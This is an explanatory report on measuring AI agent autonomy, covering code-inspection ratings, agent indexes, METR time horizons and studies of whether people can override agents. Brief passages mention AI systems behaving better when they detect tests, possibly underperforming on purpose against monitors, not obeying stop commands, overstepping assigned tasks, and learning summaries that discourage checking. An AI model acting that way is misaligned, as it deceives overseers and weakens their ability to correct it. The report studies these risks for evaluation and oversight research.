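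There is little evidence for the method so far. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and worked through two invented examples, and they present the documents as a starting point for testing. A policy also doesn't restrain an agent until someone limits what the agent is technically able to do to match the policy.

### Inspecting the code

The source code is better evidence of what an agent's developers permitted. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents by reading their *orchestration code*, the software that passes text to and from a language model, runs its tools and determines which agent acts next. The applications they studied all use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, so a rater can look for the same settings in each.

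The raters scored five attributes. Two concern impact, meaning what the system could do to the world, and three concern oversight.

| Attribute | What the rater looks for | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Code-execution setting | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment (impact) | Container and browser settings | Sealed container, no browser | Sealed container with a browser | No container |
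| Orchestration (oversight) | Limit on rounds or automatic replies | One at most | A limit above one | No limit |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Human-input setting | Always asks | Asks about ending, or mixed | Never asks |
| Observability (oversight) | Logging and display code | Display for the user | Logs | Neither |

The container is a Docker container, which keeps a program from directly altering the machine it runs on. It does not block the program's internet access unless the developer configures it to.

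Three researchers scored ten applications and then reached a consensus. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, seven had the highest score for environment, and seven had the highest score for never consulting a person. All had at least some logs or displays. GraphRAG_Ollama, which answers questions about a set of data, had the lowest score on three attributes and the middle score on the other two. Letta and Langflow had the highest score on everything except observability.

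GPT-Academic could run any code outside a container, with no limit on the number of steps, but its settings required it to consult a person every time. Averaging its five scores would put it in the middle of the range, next to applications with modest powers and modest supervision. But if the person stopped paying attention, GPT-Academic could do far more damage than those applications could. Cihon and colleagues publish the five scores separately, which keeps this difference visible.

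They also found that most developers kept the framework's default settings for oversight. But Composio consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. The people who write a popular framework may therefore set the autonomy of many products built with it.

#### Whether raters agree

Raters can read the same code and reach different conclusions, so Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. This statistic subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

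κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement between pairs of raters, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall kappa was 0.64, which is conventionally called substantial. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

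The low figure for actions seems worrying because what an agent can do is the most basic thing to know about it. The researchers explain that developers add their own tools and other frameworks, which the standard settings do not cover. Part of the low figure may also be a statistical effect. Eight of the ten applications ended up in the same category for actions, and when most cases fall into one category, raters often agree by chance and each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. If the individual ratings were spread like the consensus scores, P_e would be about 0.68 for actions and 0.38 for orchestration. The kappas would then correspond to nearly the same raw agreement, about 78% and 80%. With only ten applications, none of these figures is precise.

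#### What an inspector cannot learn from code

Code inspection avoids the cost and danger of running an agent. Cihon and colleagues hope to extend it to all open-source AutoGen applications, with AI doing some of the grading. But several things that affect autonomy are outside the code or hard to find in it.

A container may limit an agent less than its settings suggest, because the agent can call other systems over the internet and act through them. A human-input setting can also overstate human involvement, because an agent that consults the user may direct many sub-agents that never do. In Dream Team, a software development application, one sub-agent involves a person and others work without one.

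A rater can read a setting correctly and still find it hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. The answer seems to depend on what the searches and clicks do. The code also does not show whether the user understands what she is approving, how the agent behaves in an unfamiliar situation or how specific its goals will be. Finally, inspection requires code that the companies behind most commercial agents do not publish.

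### What public documents show

Outsiders usually have to rely on manuals, demos and company websites. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presented the first public database of deployed agents, compiled from such sources and from correspondence with developers. The sources gave plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer systems in more depth, with 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

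Staufer and colleagues rated the agents on the five user roles, and most did not fit a single level. Chat assistants ranged from levels 1 to 3 in ordinary use, but a "deep research" mode within the same product could range from 3 to 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4. Browser agents were at 4 or 5. After sending a request, users of Perplexity's Comet browser could not easily intervene until the agent finished.

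Business products had different levels of autonomy during design and after deployment. A company that builds an agent with HubSpot's Breeze works at levels 1 to 3, filling in templates and choosing which actions need approval. Once deployed, the agent can run at level 5, triggered by a database change with nobody involved. A reviewer who tried only the design screen would see a person making every choice and could badly underrate the product's autonomy.

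Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. For four, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent that could run by itself. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Even a level 5 agent is supposed to have an emergency off-switch, but the scale gives an agent the same label whether or not it has one.

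These ratings have limits. Seven of the researchers divided the work by subject, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They had to settle discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, or under 3%. The low rate suggests there were few careless errors, but a reviewer is more likely to agree with an answer they have seen than to reach the same answer independently, so the rate is not comparable with the kappas for code inspection. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, and only four developers sent substantive comments. The index also includes only general-purpose agents that reached at least level 2, so it does not show how autonomous AI products are on average.

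### When the label and the use differ

A rating can be accurate when the system is inspected but wrong for a customer who configures it differently. Breeze, for example, requires approval by default when a company creates an agent, but the company can change that setting. People also behave differently from what a scale would predict. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may describe operators in complex systems poorly. These models are based on how people process information, but many other things affect how people work with machines.

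A design rating is still informative when a system acts with less autonomy than its design allows. It works best as an upper limit, provided that it comes with a date and the exact configuration, and that someone later compares it with the system's logs. A product with adjustable settings needs a range, which is how Staufer and colleagues reported their ratings.

The same level number means different things on different scales. Level 3 means that the user gives advice in Feng and colleagues' scheme, while in Zhao and colleagues' it means that a person authorises each change. It has other meanings on the scales for driving and clinical AI. A buyer who hears that a product is "level 3" therefore needs to know which scale the seller used.

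### Should anyone build the top level?

Some researchers argue that nobody should build systems at the top of the scale, though they define the top differently. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by how far the model controls the program. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches a developer wrote. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it determines which step comes next and when to finish. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

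Mitchell and colleagues started from statements about agents in research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each would change with more autonomy. An agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful and efficient, but the risks to privacy, safety and security also grow as people give up control. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders. The last level adds a new risk, because an agent that writes its own code can create a breach that no developer foresaw. They see no clear benefit that would justify this, and favour systems over which people keep some control.

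They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident strongly supports requiring a human check before an irreversible act, but it is weaker support for drawing the line at code-writing, because those computers did not write their own programs. The claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but it is based on a classification of reasons and examples, without a comparison of how often agents at each level cause harm.

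Some researchers, however, think that fully autonomous systems could help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which would supposedly be fully autonomous, could help with hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people could build such a system and still keep some control over it. Feng and colleagues argue that their level 5 may be justified in a closed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

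Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use an older three-level scale. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. They give twelve arguments against it, including that a system could threaten human survival if it replaced its assigned goal with a harmful one, and that trained systems tend to pick up human faults such as prejudice and deception. They reject any time limit on their position because some of these arguments would hold however good the technology became.

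One of Adewumi and colleagues' own examples suggests that the top level is the wrong place to draw the line. They write that a weapon at the second level, which adapts but does not set its own goals, would be enough of an existential threat if it lacked responsible oversight. The danger in that case comes from the weapon having lethal authority while nobody is able to stop it, and a rule about who sets the goals would not cover that.

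Mitchell and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem of being too broad. Their table places any system that creates and executes new code at the top level. Eight of the ten AutoGen applications had permission to run arbitrary code, and ordinary coding agents routinely write and run code. Elsewhere, they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would probably exclude an agent confined to a secure container.

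A coding agent that writes its own scripts but waits for a developer to approve each one is fully autonomous by the wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table. A Breeze agent that updates customer records whenever a database changes, using tools that its owner selected, is fully autonomous by Staufer and colleagues' rating. Neither agent sets its own objectives, so a ban written in Adewumi and colleagues' terms would not apply to either.

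## Controlled tests of how much work a system can do unaided

A design rating records what a developer lets an agent do, but an agent allowed to work all night may still get stuck on the first step. To test how much an agent can do unaided, researchers can give it a task with a known solution, leave it alone and check the result. The best-known measure from such tests is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which researchers predict that a system will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Despite its name, it does not measure autonomy or the number of hours an agent can run without a person.

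### From human time to a success curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one expert succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

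METR then connects the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs the resulting agent six times on each task. The agent works without help until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text it can process, and a program scores the result.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

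Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human expert time t. The 50% horizon is h, because when t = h the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount, b.

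Suppose that an invented agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The formula gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 12% |

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which p(t) = 0.8. The log-odds are then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386, so log₂ h − log₂ t = 1.386/0.6 = 2.31. Dividing four hours by 2^2.31, or nearly five, gives about 48 minutes. If the slope were 1.2 instead, the 50% horizon would still be four hours but the 80% horizon would be about 108 minutes, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

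Real models also show a large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. A retailer would want a success rate above 80% before it let an agent move money. The invented agent's curve puts its 99% horizon at 71 seconds, but that number is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

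The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR found that an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed third, and a user may not know in advance which tasks those are.

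### The scores since 2025

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when leading models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. They estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's January 2026 revision of the suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Scores mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models had not improved between the two estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

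Models soon outgrew this suite too, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, calls it nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few tasks that the model could not do, METR could not precisely locate the task length at which it would fail half the time. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added a score for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend to estimate when agents might complete a month's or a year's work, leaves out every model above that limit.

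METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

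At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. But most of the difference between the two doubling times was already visible in January. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the doubling time was about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. A doubling time is hard to interpret without its starting date, and news reports of the update mistakenly gave four months as the figure from the original chart.

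### Errors in the human times

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the whole suite lacks a valid measurement, either because METR could not obtain one or because too few people succeeded at the task. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

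Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR typically gets about four human attempts at each task, so timing one 40-hour task properly would take about 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts might fail. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to predict human times from how well AI models do on each task, after calibrating the predictions against tasks that people have already done. This would be much cheaper than running a new study for every benchmark. But scoring models against times predicted from other models' results would be somewhat circular, especially for long tasks, where there are few human times to calibrate against.

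ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much these errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages omit, raised them by 28–47%.

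If every human completion time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the rate of growth stays the same. An error confined to the long tasks would be more serious because it would distort that rate. If experts guess 40 hours for tasks that would really take 20, the newest models' horizons will look twice as long as they are, which at the current rate adds 3.6 months of apparent progress. METR may also have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

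Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems in the data, and it predicted held-out results better. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress on the early part of METR's chart may have been less impressive than it looked. The flat stretch matters less for current models, whose horizons are far beyond it, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

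The software around the model can also affect the score. When METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks in its old and new testing systems, the horizon was 9.2 minutes in one and 6.0 minutes in the other. Scores also depend on how evaluators count runs in which an agent broke the rules. At METR, human reviewers make the final decision on suspicious runs.

### Tasks that a program can score

METR's older suites consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent's horizon on code is therefore a poor guide to how long a negotiation or an insurance claim it could handle. (Nor, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, does the chart measure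 how many jobs AI can displace.)

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Developers can use the same kind of automatic scoring to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success. The suite may therefore contain the kind of work on which models improve fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the recent speed-up on several benchmarks may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the 2025 paper, notes that the problem was already visible then, when no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

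METR's November update includes some work that needs judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's own researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did improve on the first exercise. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But it is hard to fit a trend to this kind of work, because there are only a few such tasks and a researcher may wait months to learn whether a chosen direction was a good one. METR's Matt Putz expects it to stay hard.

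Companies have begun to publish results from the real tasks that their employees give to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

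Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's chart with horizons on real work, both at 80% success. The projections were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives Naam's real-work horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

These ratios are too unreliable to use as a conversion rate. Naam did not have METR measurements for the models in question, so he inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Some of the tasks that employees delegate may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. And the two sets of hours may measure different things. METR's experts start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so they take longer than someone who knows it. If a company's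 estimates assume an employee who knows the code, the same job could count as two hours in the company's data and as a day in METR's. That would account for part of the gap, though probably not a factor of 33. The real-work data are still a good reason not to assume that a system with a one-week horizon can handle a week of ordinary work.

### Human time and running time

A time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 40 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. Usage records such as Anthropic's are a better source for how long agents work between human interventions.

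A time horizon can also understate how long a system can work unattended. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are separate jobs that many people could do in parallel. But an agent with a one-hour horizon could work through such a list for weeks without anyone present. Similarly, a refund request might take a clerk five minutes, so a program with a very short horizon could process refunds all year if the retailer accepted its mistakes.

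Cotra, who works at METR, wonders whether measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person starts to break down for tasks that take several weeks. Unlike the debugging of one failed test, a month-long software project divides quite well into pieces that different people can build at once. If that were true of all long projects, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from a shared, unwritten sense of the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software. A colleague suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would not add together the time spent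 on pieces done in parallel.

### Autonomy that a system could use

METR describes its method as a way to measure "autonomous capabilities". The method measures what an agent can do when it works alone. Every agent has full authority within the test environment, and nobody approves or corrects its steps during a run, so the score cannot reflect differences in authority or supervision.

A longer horizon does not by itself give an agent more autonomy outside the test. A refund program with a better model still needs the clerk's approval if the retailer requires it, and the same applies to far more capable systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's account, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide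 whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Task length is also a poor measure of the stakes. A doctor can sign a prescription in a few seconds, while a programmer might spend a week on a hobby game. A rule that required human approval only for tasks longer than eight hours would apply to the game but not to the prescription.

A principal can use a horizon to estimate how much authority an agent could put to good use, but the estimate also depends on what happens when the agent fails. If a developer has a reliable set of tests for a piece of code, she can let an agent attempt jobs at its 50% horizon and discard the half that don't pass. A payment can't be discarded once it has gone out, so the principal needs a much higher success rate, and therefore much shorter tasks or a person who checks. A principal might reasonably let an agent with a 12-hour horizon work freely on the tested code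 but not let it make payments unsupervised.

These tests show only what an agent can do when told to try. METR is exploring separate evaluations of what agents are likely to do in practice, including whether they would take catastrophic actions. This is difficult because AI systems typically detect tests and behave better during them. They might also deliberately underperform on capability tests, so METR runs automated monitors to catch this. If the monitors missed it, the agent's measured time horizon would be much shorter than its horizon in actual use.

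## Studies of whether people can override a system

A time horizon indicates how often an agent fails when it works alone, but a failure does less harm if somebody catches it. The chance of that is the deployment's override capacity, which depends on four steps:

1. The person notices that something may be wrong.
2. She judges correctly whether to step in.
3. She acts before the effect is final.
4. The system obeys.

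The probability that a person stops a bad action is the product of the four probabilities, provided each one covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps. With invented figures of 0.9 for noticing, 0.8 for judging, 0.7 for acting in time and 0.99 for the stop button, the product is about 0.5, so about half of the bad actions go ahead. A perfect button would raise the product only from 49.9% to 50.4%, while acting in time on 90% of cases instead of 70% would raise it to 64%. A vendor's demonstration that the button works is therefore weak evidence that anyone can stop the system.

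A supervisor who blocked every action would score perfectly on the human steps but make the system useless, so testers also need to count the good actions the supervisor blocks. On the fourth step, both tests and incidents show that people can't assume a system will obey.

### Reviewing an agent's work

People who review an agent's code can miss most of its hidden errors and still feel sure of the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, and they could read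 the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some failed to notice the defect because they ran only generic checks that could not have exposed it, while others produced evidence of the defect but misjudged what it meant.

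Activity was a poor sign of attention. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks could therefore reward reviewers who miss defects. Successful tasks also took longer (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of the extra time may have been spent repairing the code.

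A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the system completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. A participant ordering a pizza believed the log, which showed three items in the basket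 when there were two.

The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster but were only 0.18 standard deviations more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old display. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. Even so, a designer who tested only speed and user confidence would have concluded that the new interface worked better.

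### Answering approval prompts

When a prompt halts the agent until someone answers, that person has time to intervene and is alerted to the action, so a study of such prompts mainly tests the person's judgement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

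One group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven oversteps, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Oversteps blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
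|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Even the people who saw every action approved 40% of the oversteps, and they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The rules worked worst because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

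Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not alarming. No real money or data was at stake. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rules group, so the assignment was not fully random. The difference between the rules and the AI model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

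A prompt can also reach the right person at the right time but omit the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

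### Automation bias

People tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. It can make them overlook a problem the system failed to flag, or follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Software design can therefore push people towards approval, for example by letting a clerk approve a refund with one click but making her fill in a form to reject it.

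Experts also sometimes follow an AI's wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not affect how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, though the sample allowed only descriptive statistics.

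The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7% (38 of 560 assessments). This understates how often experts failed to override the AI when it was wrong, because the 560 include all the assessments in which it was right. If the AI had contradicted a correct expert in 100 cases (an invented number), the experts would have given way in 38% of them.

### Watching for a long time

A person who monitors a reliable system has little to do, and her attention fades. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) traces research on this *vigilance decrement* to Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within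 the first half hour of a monotonous task.

Partly automated cars create the same conditions, because the driver must watch the road while the car does nearly everything. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on the subject, with samples of 10 to 184 people and drives lasting from two minutes to an hour. Drivers of these cars commonly respond to emergencies more slowly than they do when driving manually, and more slowly the longer they have been driving.

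The drives in these experiments are short compared with real ones. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one car model on public roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour that is two and a half to four hours, so a typical experiment would end well before the driver was first needed. Researchers have to stage failures far more often than they would occur on the road, which may keep participants unusually alert.

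The effect is not always large. In the simulator experiment *Mind the road*, responses to hazards slowed slightly over time under automation and stayed about the same in manual driving, but time had no significant effect overall. Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that laboratories produce the decline by imposing an artificial monitoring task, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites similar declines in realistic driving, surveillance and military monitoring. A company that tests its supervisors for ten minutes should therefore expect them to notice less during an eight-hour shift, but these studies do not show how much less.

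### Taking over in time

Driving research also provides figures for the third step. Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Takeover time* runs from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on the subject. In one analysis of 520 takeover cases, the studies' mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 79 metres in 2.72 seconds. Another set of 1,143 takeovers, from four vehicle manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds.

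The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer and would not have enough time if the car allowed only the average. Takeover time also ends when the driver first turns the wheel or brakes, so it doesn't measure whether she avoided the accident.

According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve when drivers get more warning time than they need, but worsen if the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a buffer.

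Some cars have given far less warning than any of these averages. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that made them leave their lane. On average, one asked the driver to take control 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would have had almost no chance of responding in time, but one who was already watching the lane markings might have managed it. The same car can therefore have very different override capacity depending on what its driver is doing.

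### Delay and reversibility

If people cannot respond faster, a designer can delay the point at which a system's action becomes final. The third step succeeds when T ≤ D, where T is the time a person takes to respond and D is the time until the effect is final. A shop can increase D by holding every refund for an hour, and a bank can do so by keeping payments recallable until the next day. In the invented example, enough delay to make every response timely would raise override capacity from 50% to 71%. The remaining failures are errors of noticing and judging, which extra time reduces only if someone uses it to check.

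Knowing whether an action is reversible can also help people decide which actions to review closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. Participants said they became less careful as prompts repeated, clicked through familiar ones and sometimes skipped the review when time was short. Two deletions can look identical in a prompt even though only one of the files has a backup. If the agent could delete the backed-up file without asking, the user would have more attention for the other deletion.

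Delays and backups are only partial substitutes. Customers dislike waiting for refunds, and a delay would defeat the purpose of an automatic brake. A backup is useless if the agent can delete it too, and it can't undo the leak of a private message.

### Does oversight wear people down?

People may also become less able to override a system over months of use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over the work, its supervisor practises less and follows the details less closely, so she gradually loses the skill and awareness she needs to step in. As the agent improves, it fails less often, and she is less prepared when it does. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

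Experiments support the paper's claims that people over-rely on AI and that making them think before they see its answer reduces this. Another experiment the paper cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. The closest evidence for the loss of skill over time is an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies. It covers professionals at work, but it cannot rule out other causes because it lacked random assignment. The evidence of boredom among people who supervise coding agents comes mostly from their own accounts.

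Applying Bainbridge's argument to AI agents relies largely on an analogy with older automation. The most speculative part is a possible feedback loop, described by Mitchell and colleagues, in which tired people approve too readily, developers train models on those approvals, and the models learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

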